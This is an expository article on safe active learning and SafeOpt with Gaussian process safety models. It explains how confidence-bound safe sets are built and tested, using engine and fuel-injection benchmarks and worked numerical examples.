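# Safe sets in active learning with Gaussian process safety models, and how their coverage and errors are measured

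## Background: active learning when some queries are unsafe

Safe active learning is a family of methods for choosing experiments one at a time when some experiments could damage the system under study. Ordinary active learning picks each measurement by how much it should improve a model, so that the model becomes accurate after few measurements. Safe active learning also requires some measured quantity, such as temperature or pressure, to stay within a limit, and nobody knows in advance which experiments will meet this requirement. Most of these methods use a Gaussian process (GP), a model that gives a normal distribution over the unknown function's value at each input, with mean μ and standard deviation σ.

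### An engine on a test bench

*Global Safe Sequential Learning via Efficient Knowledge Transfer* (Li, Duennbier and colleagues, 2024) includes a small benchmark built from recordings of an engine prototype. Two engine settings can vary, and the recordings cover temperature, roughness (how unevenly the engine runs) and two kinds of emissions. The task is to model roughness as a function of the two settings from about a hundred measurements, while keeping the temperature at or below 1.0 on a normalized scale. About 53% of the possible settings meet that limit. Sweeping a regular grid would find all the safe settings, but it would overheat the engine at nearly half of the grid points.

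If a setting is itself dangerous at high values, bounding it is enough, and *Safe Active Learning for Gaussian Differential Equations* (2024) treats this as the easy case. The temperature limit is harder because it applies to an output. Zimmer, Li and colleagues (2022) explain in *Learning how to safely explore dynamic systems* that engineers can typically name the highest pressure an engine may reach, but usually not the inputs that keep the pressure below it. The same engine speed may produce different pressures depending on whether the engine is speeding up or slowing down.

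A list is even harder to make when safety depends on combinations of settings. *Safe Active Learning for Time-Series Modeling with Gaussian Processes* (Zimmer, Meister and Nguyen-Tuong, 2024), the corrected version of a 2018 conference paper, studies a high-pressure fuel injection system with two inputs, an actuation signal and the engine speed. Some combinations of the two raise the fuel rail pressure enough to damage the hardware. Setting a separate range for each input would either allow some dangerous combinations or rule out many harmless ones.

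The engineers have a sensor that measures the *safety variable*, the quantity that decides whether an input is safe. The safety variable must stay at or above a limit called the *threshold*, T. An upper limit can be written the same way by changing signs. For example, requiring a temperature to be at or below 1.0 is the same as requiring its negative to be at or above −1.0. If a system has several safety variables, an input is safe only if each one is at or above its own threshold.

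The function to be learned, f, may differ from the safety variable. In the engine benchmark, f is roughness and the safety variable is temperature, but Li and colleagues also ran the benchmark with temperature as both. The two also coincide in the fuel injection system, where the engineers want a model of the rail pressure and high rail pressure is the danger. There Zimmer and colleagues compute the safety variable as 1 − exp((ψ − ψ_max)/λ), where ψ is the measured pressure, ψ_max is the limit of 18 megapascals, and λ sets how steeply the value drops near the limit. This value is positive below the limit and zero at it, so T = 0.

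### The query loop

The methods share a loop, which Li and colleagues set out roughly as follows.

1. Begin with *seed data*: measurements at a few inputs that an expert already knows to be safe.
2. Fit one GP to the measurements of f and one to each safety variable.
3. Go through the *pool*, the finite list of candidate inputs, and keep those that the safety GPs certify. These form the safe set S_N, where N is the number of observations so far. Roughly, an input gets in if its predicted safety value clears T with a few standard deviations to spare.
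4. Within the safe set, pick the input with the highest score for usefulness.
5. Run the experiment there, record f and the safety variables, add the result to the data, remove the input from the pool, and go back to step 2.

The engine benchmark starts with 20 seed points and makes 100 queries from a pool of 3,000 candidates. Other set-ups differ in scale and in what counts as a query. For the injection system, Zimmer and colleagues start with 25 short runs around a point that an expert chose. Each query is a ramp through five successive input points, because the pressure depends on both the recent past and the current setting.

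Safe active learning requires seed data that include a safe starting point. Without one, there is no basis for inferring which other points are safe, and the first query could be unsafe.

The pool is a convenience, because scoring every input on a finite list is much simpler than maximizing a score over a continuous space under an uncertain constraint. Fitting a GP to N observations takes time proportional to N³, and predicting over the pool takes time proportional to the pool size times N². With N in the hundreds, this is manageable even for pools of tens or hundreds of thousands of inputs.

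### What a Gaussian process predicts

GPs are by far the most common models in Bayesian optimization, a related field that uses similar models to search for the best setting of a system. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 110 papers with hardware experiments and found only one that did not use a GP. GPs are useful for safety work because they give a standard deviation with each prediction, which indicates how far to trust the prediction at an untried input.

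Before any data are collected, the model usually predicts the same mean and standard deviation at every input, 0 and 1 if the data are normalized. The *kernel* k(x, x′) gives the covariance between the values at x and x′, and so affects how a measurement at one input changes the prediction at the other. Most kernels depend only on the distance between the two inputs, with values near 1 for close inputs and near 0 for distant ones.

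The *length scale* ℓ sets how far apart two inputs can be while their function values remain strongly correlated. If it is long, the function changes slowly, and one measurement is informative about a wide area. For two inputs a distance d apart, the squared-exponential kernel, k = exp(−d²/2ℓ²), falls to 0.3 at about 1.55 length scales, to 0.1 at 2.15 and to 0.002 at 3.5. The Matérn-5/2 kernel, which allows for somewhat rougher functions, falls similarly at first but doesn't reach 0.002 until about 4.5 length scales.

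Suppose the safety variable has readings z = (z_1, …, z_N) at the inputs x_1, …, x_N. The prediction at a new input x is then a normal distribution with mean and variance

μ_N(x) = k_N(x)ᵀ (K_N + σ_n² I)⁻¹ z

σ_N²(x) = k(x, x) − k_N(x)ᵀ (K_N + σ_n² I)⁻¹ k_N(x)

Here k_N(x) is the column of kernel values between x and each measured input, K_N is the N × N matrix of kernel values among the measured inputs, σ_n² is the variance of the measurement noise, and I is the identity matrix. The mean is a weighted sum of the readings. The variance starts at its prior value k(x, x) and shrinks more when x correlates more strongly with the inputs already measured. With the kernel fixed, σ depends on where the measurements were taken but not on the readings z, which do not appear in the second formula.

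These formulas describe the underlying value. The next sensor reading has the same mean but a larger variance, σ_N² + σ_n².

The predicted probability that x is safe, meaning that its safety value is at least T, is Φ((μ − T)/σ), where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the prediction at x. Φ is the standard normal distribution function, so Φ(a) is the probability that a draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is at most a. The probability of being safe is 0.5 when the predicted mean equals the threshold, about 0.84 when it is one standard deviation above, and about 0.977 when it is two above.

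This made-up example has a single engine setting, x. The safety variable is the normalized margin between the temperature and its limit, so the threshold T is 0. The model uses a squared-exponential kernel with length scale 1, prior variance 1 and noise variance 0.01. The only seed measurement, at x = 0, gave a margin of 1.5. At x = 1, the kernel value is exp(−0.5) ≈ 0.607, so the predicted mean is 0.607 × 1.5/1.01 ≈ 0.90. The variance is 1 − 0.607²/1.01 ≈ 0.64, so σ ≈ 0.80. The mean is 1.13 standard deviations above the threshold, so the model's probability that x = 1 is safe is Φ(1.13) ≈ 0.87.

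| Input x | Measurements so far | μ | σ | Probability of being safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | at 0 | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.997 |
| 1 | at 0 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| 3 | at 0 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| 1 | at 0 and 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.34 | 0.985 |

Safe sets grow outward from the data in short steps. Suppose the safe set admits only inputs whose probability of being safe is at least 0.977. After the seed measurement, x = 0.5 qualifies and x = 1 does not. At x = 3 the seed measurement has almost no effect on the prediction, and the probability of being safe is close to 0.5. Suppose the loop then queries x = 0.5 and the sensor returns a margin of 1.2. The predicted margin at x = 1 falls from 0.90 to 0.74, because the readings are decreasing in that direction. But σ at x = 1 falls by more than half, which raises the probability of being safe above the threshold, so x = 1 enters the safe set.

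All of this depends on a sensible length scale. If ℓ is too long, σ is too small far from the data, and the model certifies inputs as safe without enough evidence. Practitioners usually choose the length scale, prior variance and noise variance that make the observed data most probable. Stenger and colleagues warn that these estimates can be poor when there are few observations, and they recommend adding a prior distribution over the parameters. Safe learning is especially prone to this problem because it has the least data when it first moves beyond the seed inputs.

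### Learning a function or finding its maximum

Methods differ at step 4 of the loop, in which queries count as useful. According to *Amortized Safe Active Learning for Real-Time Data Acquisition* (Li, Toussaint and colleagues, 2025), active learning explores the complete space, whereas Bayesian optimization searches only among inputs that might be the optimum. Safe versions of both date from 2015.

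Schreiter, Nguyen-Tuong and colleagues (2015) introduced the version for learning a function, safe active learning (SAL), in *Safe Exploration for Active Learning with Gaussian Processes*. They wanted to learn accurate regression models of combustion engines and gas turbines from a limited number of measurements, while avoiding critical regions. Their safety model was a GP classifier, which sorts inputs into safe and unsafe. Later SAL work mostly fits a GP to a continuous safety variable. This variable shows how far a measurement is from the limit, so queries can approach the boundary slowly.

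SAL usually queries the input with the highest *predictive entropy*, a measure of the model's uncertainty about the outcome. For a normal distribution, this entropy is ½ log(2πeσ²), which depends only on the standard deviation σ and increases with it, so SAL measures f where its standard deviation is largest within the safe set. Li and colleagues add up the entropies of f and all the safety variables, so their rule also favors queries that reduce uncertainty about safety. For ramps, which have several points each, Zimmer and colleagues use the determinant of the covariance matrix to measure the points' joint uncertainty.

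When f and the safety variable are the same function, the input x = 1 in the table is expected to give more information than x = 0.5 (σ is 0.80 against 0.48), but it fails the safety test. The most informative inputs tend to be the hardest to certify as safe, so queries chosen by this rule collect near the edge of the safe set.

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) presents SafeOpt, a method that searches for the input with the highest value of f. In its original form, f is also the safety variable. One application, using data from rats, is electrical stimulation of the spinal cord after injury. SafeOpt searches for the electrode configuration that produces the strongest muscle response. Bad configurations are often painful, so every configuration tried must produce a response above a threshold. The target is the best input that safe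 steps from the seed data can reach, which may not be the global maximum because a higher peak may lie beyond an unsafe gap. At each round, SafeOpt queries the most uncertain input among those that could enlarge the safe set or could turn out to be the maximum.

The two aims require different coverage. A SAL run needs a good model over the whole safe region, and any part it never reaches adds to the error, whereas a SafeOpt run can leave a safe area poorly mapped if that area cannot contain the maximum or lead to new safe inputs. The methods are otherwise similar enough that Li and colleagues describe the selection rules as interchangeable, since using SafeOpt's rule in step 4 turns the SAL loop into a safe optimizer.

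Ordinary Bayesian optimization has no step 3. Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with GP-UCB, a standard method that queries the input with the highest value of the mean plus a multiple of σ, whether or not that input is known to be safe. They tested both methods on film recommendation, using the average rating as the threshold and starting from one film that a user had rated 5 out of 5. SafeOpt's first four recommendations all scored above the threshold, while GP-UCB's fourth fell below it.

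Constrained Bayesian optimization accounts for an unknown constraint but requires only the final answer to satisfy it. One common approach multiplies each candidate's score by the probability that the candidate meets the constraint. In the first stage of the example, the input x = 1 would keep 87% of its score and could easily be chosen for the next trial, whereas a safe method would exclude it. Discounting scores this way is reasonable when a failed trial wastes only the trial, but it is a poor choice when the failure can wreck an engine.

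Safe methods also carry some risk of unsafe trials. Zimmer and colleagues point out that an algorithm required to be 100% safe could never leave its initial area, because no prediction about an untried input is certain. Every step outward has some probability of breaking the limit, and the user has to decide how much to accept.

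## Building the safe set from a confidence bound

An input enters the safe set if even a pessimistic prediction of its safety value clears the threshold. The pessimistic prediction is the *lower confidence bound*, μ(x) − √β σ(x), where the *confidence multiplier* √β is a positive number that the user chooses. After N observations the safe set is

S_N = {x in the pool : μ(x) − √β σ(x) ≥ T}

Here μ and σ come from the GP fitted to those N observations. Li and colleagues recompute the set after every refit, so inputs can leave it as well as enter it. A lower-than-predicted reading reduces the predicted mean nearby and can push an input's bound back below the threshold.

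### The pointwise test

Many papers state the rule as a probability. Write q(x) for the true value of the safety variable at x. Since Φ increases with its argument, the probability of being safe, Φ((μ − T)/σ), is at least Φ(√β) exactly when (μ − T)/σ is at least √β, and rearranging that gives μ − √β σ ≥ T. So the conditions

μ(x) − √β σ(x) ≥ T  and  P(q(x) ≥ T) ≥ Φ(√β)

select the same inputs. With √β = 2 the required probability is about 0.977, the cut-off in the earlier example with one engine setting. Papers that use the probability form usually write the requirement as 1 − α, where the *tolerance* α = 1 − Φ(√β) is the largest unsafe probability that one safety model may give to an input in the set.

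Notation varies between papers. Schillinger (2019), in *Safe and Dynamic Design of Experiments*, writes the multiplier as ν and uses 2.33 in an example, which corresponds to a probability of 0.99. Li and colleagues credit the rule to Sui and colleagues, although Sui's original SafeOpt algorithm also relies on a limit on how steeply the safety function can change.

The table shows the test for three inputs, with T = 0 and √β = 2. The last two columns show the same test for a noisy sensor reading, which the next part explains.

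| Input | μ | σ | μ − 2σ | Probability that the true value is safe | Bound for a reading with noise 0.1 | Probability that the reading is safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.994 | 0.175 | 0.992 |
| B | 1.0 | 0.6 | −0.20 | 0.952 | −0.217 | 0.950 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.994 | −0.115 | 0.82 |

A passes. B has the same predicted mean but fails, even though its probability of being safe under the model is about 95%. B would pass if a nearby measurement reduced σ to 0.5 and left the mean unchanged. C's predicted mean is ten times closer to the threshold than A's, but C still passes because its σ is very small.

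A and C have the same probability of being safe because both means are 2.5 standard deviations above the threshold. The test does not account for the size of a violation. Under the model, the true value at A has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being below −0.24, while the true value at C has the same chance of being below −0.02. If the system can tolerate a small violation but not a large one, A is the riskier query.

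The user can account for how severe a violation would be by changing √β, but this changes the test for every input. Zimmer and colleagues recommend a required probability of safety close to 1 if a violation could cause a crash or an explosion, and a lower probability if it would mainly cause an unwanted shutdown.

### True value or sensor reading

The σ in the rule leaves out measurement noise. Replacing it with √(σ² + σ_n²), the standard deviation of the next sensor reading, makes the rule test whether that reading will clear the threshold.

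Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. At C, the combined standard deviation is 0.108 instead of 0.04, so the bound falls to −0.115 and C drops out of the safe set. The bound at A hardly changes because σ there is four times the noise standard deviation.

The right test depends on what causes the harm. If high pressure can burst a pipe, the actual pressure is the danger, so the noise-free test is appropriate. An emergency stop reacts to the reading, so noise alone can trigger it even when the true pressure is safe. On the fuel injection system that Zimmer and colleagues studied, the run stops when the system detects a pressure violation, and the trajectory then counts as unsafe, so the test for a noisy reading fits better. Schillinger, Ortelt and colleagues note in *Safe Active Learning of a High Pressure Fuel Supply System* that stops waste measurement time and stress the test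 engine even where automation prevents the limit violation itself.

The noisy test is stricter than the noise-free test, so any input that passes it also passes the noise-free one. It also keeps a strip along the boundary permanently outside the safe set. More measurements can shrink σ toward zero, but they do not reduce σ_n, so the mean has to be at least T + √β σ_n, which is 0.2 in this example. Inputs in the strip can give unsafe readings even when their true values are known exactly. At an input whose true value is 0.1, about 16% of readings would fall below zero.

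Some papers use a safety test that does not match their aim. Li and colleagues want the measured, noisy safety values to meet their thresholds, but their rule uses the noise-free σ. One of their illustrations has T = 0, √β = 2 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, the same values as here. Their safe set can include inputs with predicted means between 0 and 0.2, where the chance of a reading below the threshold is higher than the stated tolerance.

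### Several safety variables and two-sided limits

If there are several safety variables, the safe set is the intersection of their individual safe sets, so adding a variable can shrink it but never enlarge it.

With J independent safety variables, an input in the intersection has a probability of at least (1 − α)^J of satisfying all the limits. For two variables and √β = 2, this is 0.955. An input can meet this joint condition without being in the intersection, although Li and colleagues describe the two as equivalent. For example, an input that is safe with probability 0.999 for temperature and 0.96 for pressure has a joint probability of 0.959, which is above 0.955, but it is outside the intersection because its pressure probability is below 0.977. Requiring only that the joint probability be at least (1 − α)^J therefore gives a somewhat larger safe set. If the variables are dependent,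 the product formula no longer applies, but an input in the intersection still satisfies all the limits with probability at least 1 − Jα.

Schillinger combines the variables before fitting any safety model. He rescales each variable so that it equals 1 at its lowest expected value, 0 at its upper limit and is negative above that limit, then takes the smallest of the rescaled values. A single GP can model this minimum, but the minimum has a kink wherever a different variable becomes the smallest, and the squared-exponential kernel assumes a smooth function.

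For an upper limit U, changing signs turns the rule into μ + √β σ ≤ U. A two-sided limit L ≤ q(x) ≤ U needs both tests, which can share one GP. Suppose L = 0, U = 2, μ = 1 and σ = 0.5. With √β = 2, the bounds are exactly 0 and 2, so the input passes. But the true value has a 2.3% chance of being too low and another 2.3% chance of being too high, so the unsafe probability is about 4.6%, or twice α. A paper that sets a limit on the probability of the whole interval,

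Φ((U − μ)/σ) − Φ((L − μ)/σ) ≥ 1 − α,

would exclude this input. Two-sided limits also put a ceiling on σ. No input can pass both bounds while σ exceeds (U − L)/(2√β), even if its mean is exactly halfway between the limits.

The scale of the safety variable also affects the safe set. Squaring or taking the logarithm of a positive pressure, and converting the limit the same way, leaves the truly safe inputs unchanged but gives the GP a different function to fit. Schillinger explains that a function that crosses the threshold steeply allows faster exploration but is riskier if the kernel parameters are wrong. A function that is nearly flat at the threshold slows exploration, because σ must become very small before inputs near the boundary count as safe. A suitable scale is hard to choose in advance, since the user doesn't yet know how the measured quantity depends on the inputs. For the fuel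 system he uses the linear form 1 − p/p_max, where p is the pressure and p_max its limit.

### Learning from pass-or-fail labels

The rule so far assumes that each experiment returns a number for the safety variable. Schreiter and colleagues' 2015 classifier can also learn from experiments that return only pass or fail. According to Schillinger and colleagues, whose team included Schreiter, it models a *discriminative function* g, which is positive at safe inputs and negative at unsafe ones. Another function converts g into a probability. The training data can be labels (+1 for safe, −1 for unsafe) or, where measurements give more detail, graded values between −1 and 1. The original method assumes that little such detail is available deep inside the safe region.

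The classifier's final test can look the same. In Schillinger's illustration, an input passes if the mean of g minus ν standard deviations is at least zero. However, the classifier computes that mean and standard deviation differently. With numerical readings and Gaussian noise, the GP formulas are exact. Labels do not have Gaussian noise, so the classifier uses the *Laplace approximation*, which replaces the true distribution of g with a normal distribution centered on its most probable values.

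Labels also don't record how far g is from the limit. In Schillinger's artificial example, the classifier made five unsafe queries in a row, all close together, before finding a safe one. Each failure showed only that g was negative. It might have been just below zero, so a point very close by could still be safe. The failed experiments also returned no output for f, so the most informative input stayed the same and the next query was very close to the last.

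If the seed data lie well inside the safe region, every label may be a pass. The usual method of fitting the kernel parameters does not work when all the labels are the same, and it may give a length scale that is too long.

For these reasons, Schillinger and colleagues replaced the classifier with ordinary GP regression on the graded value. This restores the exact formulas, but an unsafe experiment may still end without a usable reading. When that happens on the fuel system, the automation tries nearby inputs until one gives a measurement. In a controller-tuning application, Schillinger records a fixed value, such as −0.1, for a failed experiment. A more negative value would make later exploration more cautious, but any such value is invented and breaks the assumption of Gaussian noise. If a system reports only pass or fail, regression loses most of its advantage, and a classifier is the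 more natural model.

Regression also needs a sensible length scale. Schillinger and colleagues compared ways of choosing it in a simulated fuel system, with 25 measurements per run and ten runs per method. When they fitted the parameters to 5 initial points and kept them fixed, an average of 14.7 measurements per run were unsafe. With 12 initial points, the average was 1.2. They also tried refitting during the run, capping the length scale at a quarter of each input's range until 10 points were available and at half the range until 20 were. This gave an average of 0.8 unsafe measurements per run and needed no initial set of points. The cap is a heuristic, but the comparison shows that the same kind of safety test can allow many more unsafe measurements when σ is too small.

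### Paths on which every point must be safe

Many systems cannot jump from one input to another. An engine takes time to change speed, and the pressure can exceed its limit on the way even if the final input is safe. A trajectory is safe only if the safety variable stays at or above T at every point along it.

A path whose points each pass the pointwise test can still have a lower probability of being safe as a whole. Suppose a ramp has five points, each with a 0.977 probability of being safe. The whole ramp would be safe with probability 0.977⁵, or about 0.89, if the errors were independent, and 0.977 if they were perfectly correlated. Predictions at neighboring points are strongly correlated, so the true value usually lies between these two, but it can't be calculated from the five separate probabilities alone. Subtracting the sum of the five risks from 1 gives a conservative lower bound,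 0.886 here, but with 50 such points the sum exceeds 1 and the bound is uninformative.

Schillinger and colleagues nevertheless checked waypoints separately. They describe this as a quick-to-compute approximation that works well when the safety function is smooth enough. Their engine returned to the same safe point after each measurement and approached the next input from there. The method therefore needs safe straight paths only from that point, not between every pair of safe inputs.

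Zimmer and colleagues use the joint distribution instead. For a path with m points and safety values z_1, …, z_m, shifted so that T = 0, they require

P(z_1 ≥ 0, …, z_m ≥ 0) > 1 − α

The GP gives the means at all m points and the covariances between them. The probability is then an integral over an m-dimensional normal distribution, which in general has no closed form. It is usually estimated by *Monte Carlo sampling*, which draws M possible sets of safety values along the path and counts the share in which at least one value falls below zero. Because this checks the path only at the m points, it can miss a narrow dip between two of them.

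Strict tolerances require many samples. *Efficiently Computable Safety Bounds for Gaussian Processes in Active Learning* (Tebbe, Zimmer and colleagues, 2024) explains that deciding about a path whose unsafe probability is close to α takes a number of samples proportional to 1/α. With α = 0.001, a thousand samples from such a path contain on average one unsafe draw, so the estimate could easily be zero or double the true value. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of α takes about 100,000 samples. Generating M samples takes time proportional to Mm², after a one-time computation that takes time proportional to m³, and the optimizer may check many candidate paths.

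### Estimating the median instead of the tail

Tebbe and colleagues avoid sampling the rare event directly. Let Z_t be the uncertain safety value at position t on the path and μ_t its predicted mean, again with T = 0. If μ_t is zero or negative anywhere, the path has at least a 50% chance of being unsafe, and they reject it. Otherwise they define

X_t = (μ_t − Z_t)/μ_t

X_t is the shortfall of Z_t below its predicted mean, as a fraction of that mean. It averages zero at every point and reaches 1 when Z_t falls to the threshold, so the path is unsafe if the *supremum* (largest value) of X_t along it is 1 or more.

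The *Borell-TIS inequality* limits how far the supremum of a zero-mean GP is likely to rise above its median. Let m̃ be the median of the supremum, and let σ̃ be the largest standard deviation of X_t on the path. Provided that m̃ is at most 1,

P(path is unsafe) ≤ 1 − Φ((1 − m̃)/σ̃)

For a path with a single point, m̃ is 0 and σ̃ is σ/μ, so the right-hand side equals 1 − Φ(μ/σ), the unsafe probability in the pointwise rule. Longer paths have a larger median m̃ because the value can dip in more places. With m̃ = 0.2 and σ̃ = 0.25, for example, the bound is 1 − Φ(3.2), or about 0.0007, so the path passes at α = 0.001.

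The median is much easier to estimate than the probability of a rare event, because about half the samples fall on each side of it. With 400 samples, the true median lies between the 45th and 55th percentiles of the sample with about 95% confidence, whatever the value of α. Tebbe and colleagues begin with 100 samples and keep doubling the number until a confidence interval for the bound lies entirely above or below α. If they reach a maximum number of samples without a decision, they reject the path.

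An upper bound can exceed α when the true unsafe probability does not, so the method rejects some acceptable paths. In a one-dimensional example with 50 points on the path, the bound nearly matched an estimate from a million samples. To reduce unnecessary rejections, a hybrid version accepts a path if either the median bound or direct sampling shows it to be safe, and rejects it early only if direct sampling shows it to be unsafe.

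Tebbe and colleagues gave each method the same computing time on two tasks: learning a standard two-variable test function and modeling the rail pressure of the fuel injection system. These are their averages over ten runs with α = 0.001. Error is the learned model's root-mean-square error, and its scale differs between the two tasks.

| Method | Test function: iterations | Error | Unsafe training points | Fuel system: iterations | Error | Unsafe training points |
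|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of samples | 10.6 | 0.348 | 0 | 12.5 | 11.72 | 1.2 |
| Direct sampling with early stopping | 31.4 | 0.243 | 0 | 94.9 | 11.54 | 6.1 |
| Median bound | 59.1 | 0.162 | 0.1 | 131.1 | 11.07 | 7.8 |
| Hybrid | 64.6 | 0.174 | 0.3 | 134.3 | 10.92 | 10.8 |

On the test function, the median bound allowed more than five times as many iterations as fixed sampling and cut the error by more than half. On the fuel system, it allowed about ten times as many iterations but reduced the error by only 6%. Part of the speed-up arises because the fixed method drew enough samples to respect the strictest tolerance, 409,600 per safety check on the test function and about 3.3 million on the fuel system. Early stopping alone accounts for much of the gain in iterations, especially on the fuel system. Adding the median bound raised the number of iterations further, from 31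 to 59 on the test function and from 95 to 131 on the fuel system.

The bound requires safety values along the path to be normally distributed, and in some systems they are not. In *Safe Active Learning for Gaussian Differential Equations*, the GP describes how fast the system's state changes. The state comes from solving a differential equation, so it generally does not follow a normal distribution. The method therefore samples whole functions from the GP, solves the equation for each, and counts how many solutions stay within the state's limits at every time step. In one test, both state variables of an oscillator had to stay between −4 and 4.

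For controller tuning, Schillinger avoids the joint calculation by using a single safety variable for the whole path. The inputs are the controller's parameters, and the safety variable depends on the highest output during a fixed test run. The pointwise rule therefore applies again. This works because every query repeats the same test run.

The fuel-system results also show that calculating the probability more accurately is not enough to meet the tolerance. If the GP's probabilities were correct, a tolerance of 0.001 per path would lead to about 0.13 unsafe paths in 131 iterations, yet the median-bound runs collected an average of 7.8 unsafe training points. Fixed sampling, which uses millions of draws per check, also produced far more unsafe points than the tolerance implies. The excess probably comes from errors in the GP's predictions, which a more accurate calculation with the same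 GP cannot correct.

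## How SafeOpt certifies and grows its safe set

To test whether a new input is safe, SafeOpt, an optimizer from 2015, takes the lower confidence bound at an input already in the safe set and subtracts the most that the safety variable could fall between the two inputs. The pointwise test instead uses the lower confidence bound at the new input itself.

This requires a limit on slope, the *Lipschitz constant* L. If q is the safety variable, then for any two inputs x and x′

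|q(x) − q(x′)| ≤ L d(x, x′)

where d is the distance between them. The user has to supply L before the run starts.

### One round of the algorithm

SafeOpt makes one query per round. In round t, the algorithm of Sui and colleagues does the following.

1. Compute the GP's confidence interval at each input, Q_t(x) = [μ_{t−1}(x) − √β_t σ_{t−1}(x), μ_{t−1}(x) + √β_t σ_{t−1}(x)], from the readings of the earlier rounds. The multiplier has a subscript because the safety proof lets it change from round to round.
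2. Intersect this interval with all the earlier ones for the same input: C_t(x) = C_{t−1}(x) ∩ Q_t(x). Call the lower end of the result ℓ_t(x), the upper end u_t(x) and the width w_t(x).
3. Put x′ in the safe set S_t if some x in S_{t−1} satisfies ℓ_t(x) − L d(x, x′) ≥ T.
4. Within S_t, find the inputs that could enlarge the safe set or could be the maximum, and query the one with the widest interval.

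Step 3 is sound if the lower bound ℓ_t(x) and the Lipschitz constant L are both valid. The true value at x is then at least ℓ_t(x), and it can drop by at most L d(x, x′) between x and x′, so the value at x′ is at least T.

Suppose ℓ_t(x) = 1.2, T = 0.5 and L = 2. The lower bound at x is 0.7 above the threshold, and the safety function can fall by at most 2 per unit of distance, so SafeOpt certifies every input within 0.7/2 = 0.35 of x. To expand the safe set further, it usually has to query near the edge of the set. If a reading at an input 0.3 from x raises the lower bound there to 1.0, SafeOpt can certify every input within 0.25 of that input, which extends the safe set to as far as 0.55 from x.

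The seed inputs start with the interval [T, ∞), and all other inputs start with the whole real line. A lower bound of exactly T leaves no margin for certifying other inputs, so each seed certifies only itself and the first query must be at a seed.

The size of the certified set depends heavily on L. In the earlier example with one engine setting, the only reading was a margin of 1.5 at x = 0, and T was 0. With √β = 2, the lower bound at x = 0 is 1.29. Setting L = 2 certifies inputs out to x = 0.64, close to the pointwise test's reach of 0.66. Setting L = 4 certifies them only out to x = 0.32. Setting L = 1 certifies them out to x = 1.29, where the GP's probability of safety is only 0.76.

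Functions drawn from that GP have slopes with a standard deviation of 1 at each input. They would be steeper than 1 at about a third of inputs and steeper than 2 at about 5%, so L = 1 is too low. For their synthetic tests, Sui and colleagues estimated L from the gradients of several functions drawn from the GP. That was reasonable because the test functions came from the same GP, but an engineer with a real machine has no guarantee that the GP matches it.

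### Why this set never shrinks

Because SafeOpt intersects the intervals across rounds, ℓ_t(x) never decreases. If x certifies x′ in one round, it does so in every later round, because L and the distance between them are fixed. The seeds always certify themselves. By induction, S_0 ⊆ S_1 ⊆ S_2 ⊆ ⋯.

The pointwise set does not automatically keep inputs that were certified earlier, so an input can drop out after a reading that is worse than expected. Refitting the kernel can also remove inputs if it shortens the length scale and so increases σ.

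Suppose an input's interval is [0.6, 1.8] in one round and [0.2, 0.9] in the next, and T is 0.5. The pointwise test rejects the input in the second round because 0.2 is below 0.5. SafeOpt keeps it because it uses the intersection of the two intervals, [0.6, 0.9], whose lower bound is above 0.5.

Which test is safer depends on whether the intervals contain the true function. SafeOpt's proof assumes a *uniform bound*, a confidence band that contains the true function at every input and in every round simultaneously, with probability at least 1 − δ. If the band holds, the true value is in both intervals and is therefore at least 0.6, so SafeOpt is right to keep the input and the pointwise test drops a safe input unnecessarily.

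If the true value is 0.4, the first interval was wrong, and SafeOpt will never correct the mistake. It may query the unsafe input again and use it to certify neighbors. The pointwise test can withdraw the certificate, but this does not undo earlier queries. If a later interval were [0.1, 0.5], its intersection with [0.6, 0.9] would be empty. This would be clear evidence that the model is wrong, but the 2015 algorithm has no step for handling an empty intersection.

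Permanent certificates also assume that the system stays the same. Stenger and colleagues review tuning problems in which it changes, for example because actuators wear, and old data become stale. A lower bound computed when an actuator was new could remain in use after wear has made it false.

### Expanders and maximizers

Step 4 uses two subsets of the safe set. An *expander* is an input that could certify a new input as safe if its true value were as high as its upper bound. Formally, x is an expander if at least one x′ outside S_t satisfies u_t(x) − L d(x, x′) ≥ T. A *maximizer* is an input that might still be the best in the safe set, meaning that its upper bound is at least as high as the largest lower bound in the set.

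Here are four inputs in a safe set, with T = 0.5 and L = 2. The largest lower bound is 1.6, at C.

| Input | ℓ | u | Width | Distance to nearest input outside the set | Best possible reach, (u − T)/L | Expander | Maximizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.50 | no | no |
| B | 0.6 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.40 | yes | no |
| C | 1.6 | 1.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.70 | no | yes |
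| D | 1.1 | 1.7 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.60 | no | yes |

SafeOpt queries B. A has the widest interval, so a SAL rule based only on uncertainty would choose it, but A cannot be the maximum or certify anything new. If the query narrows B's interval to [0.9, 1.1], B certifies every point within 0.2 of it and the safe set grows. If the interval becomes [0.6, 0.65], B could certify points at most 0.075 away, so it is no longer an expander and SafeOpt queries D next.

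While the safe set stays the same, the sets of expanders and maximizers shrink as the intervals narrow. Both can grow again when new inputs enter the safe set. The user can stop the run once no expander or maximizer has an interval wider than a chosen accuracy ε. SafeOpt then recommends the input with the highest lower bound.

To test whether querying expanders helps, Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with Safe-UCB, which always queries the input in the safe set with the highest upper bound. They drew 100 random functions on a 50 × 50 grid and ran both methods for 100 rounds from 100 different safe seeds per function. On average, SafeOpt came closer to the best value it could safely reach. In some runs, Safe-UCB got stuck at a local peak because reaching a higher one required querying boundary inputs with values barely above the threshold, which its rule did not select.

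### The reachable set

Even a perfect run of SafeOpt may leave part of the safe region uncertified. Sui and colleagues describe how far a run can get by supposing that an algorithm has learned q to within ε everywhere in a set S. In one step it can then certify

R_ε(S) = S ∪ {x : some x′ in S has q(x′) − ε − L d(x′, x) ≥ T}

If we start from the seeds and repeat this step until it adds no new points, we get the *reachable set*, R̄_ε(S_0). The definition includes ε because noisy measurements never determine the function's value exactly.

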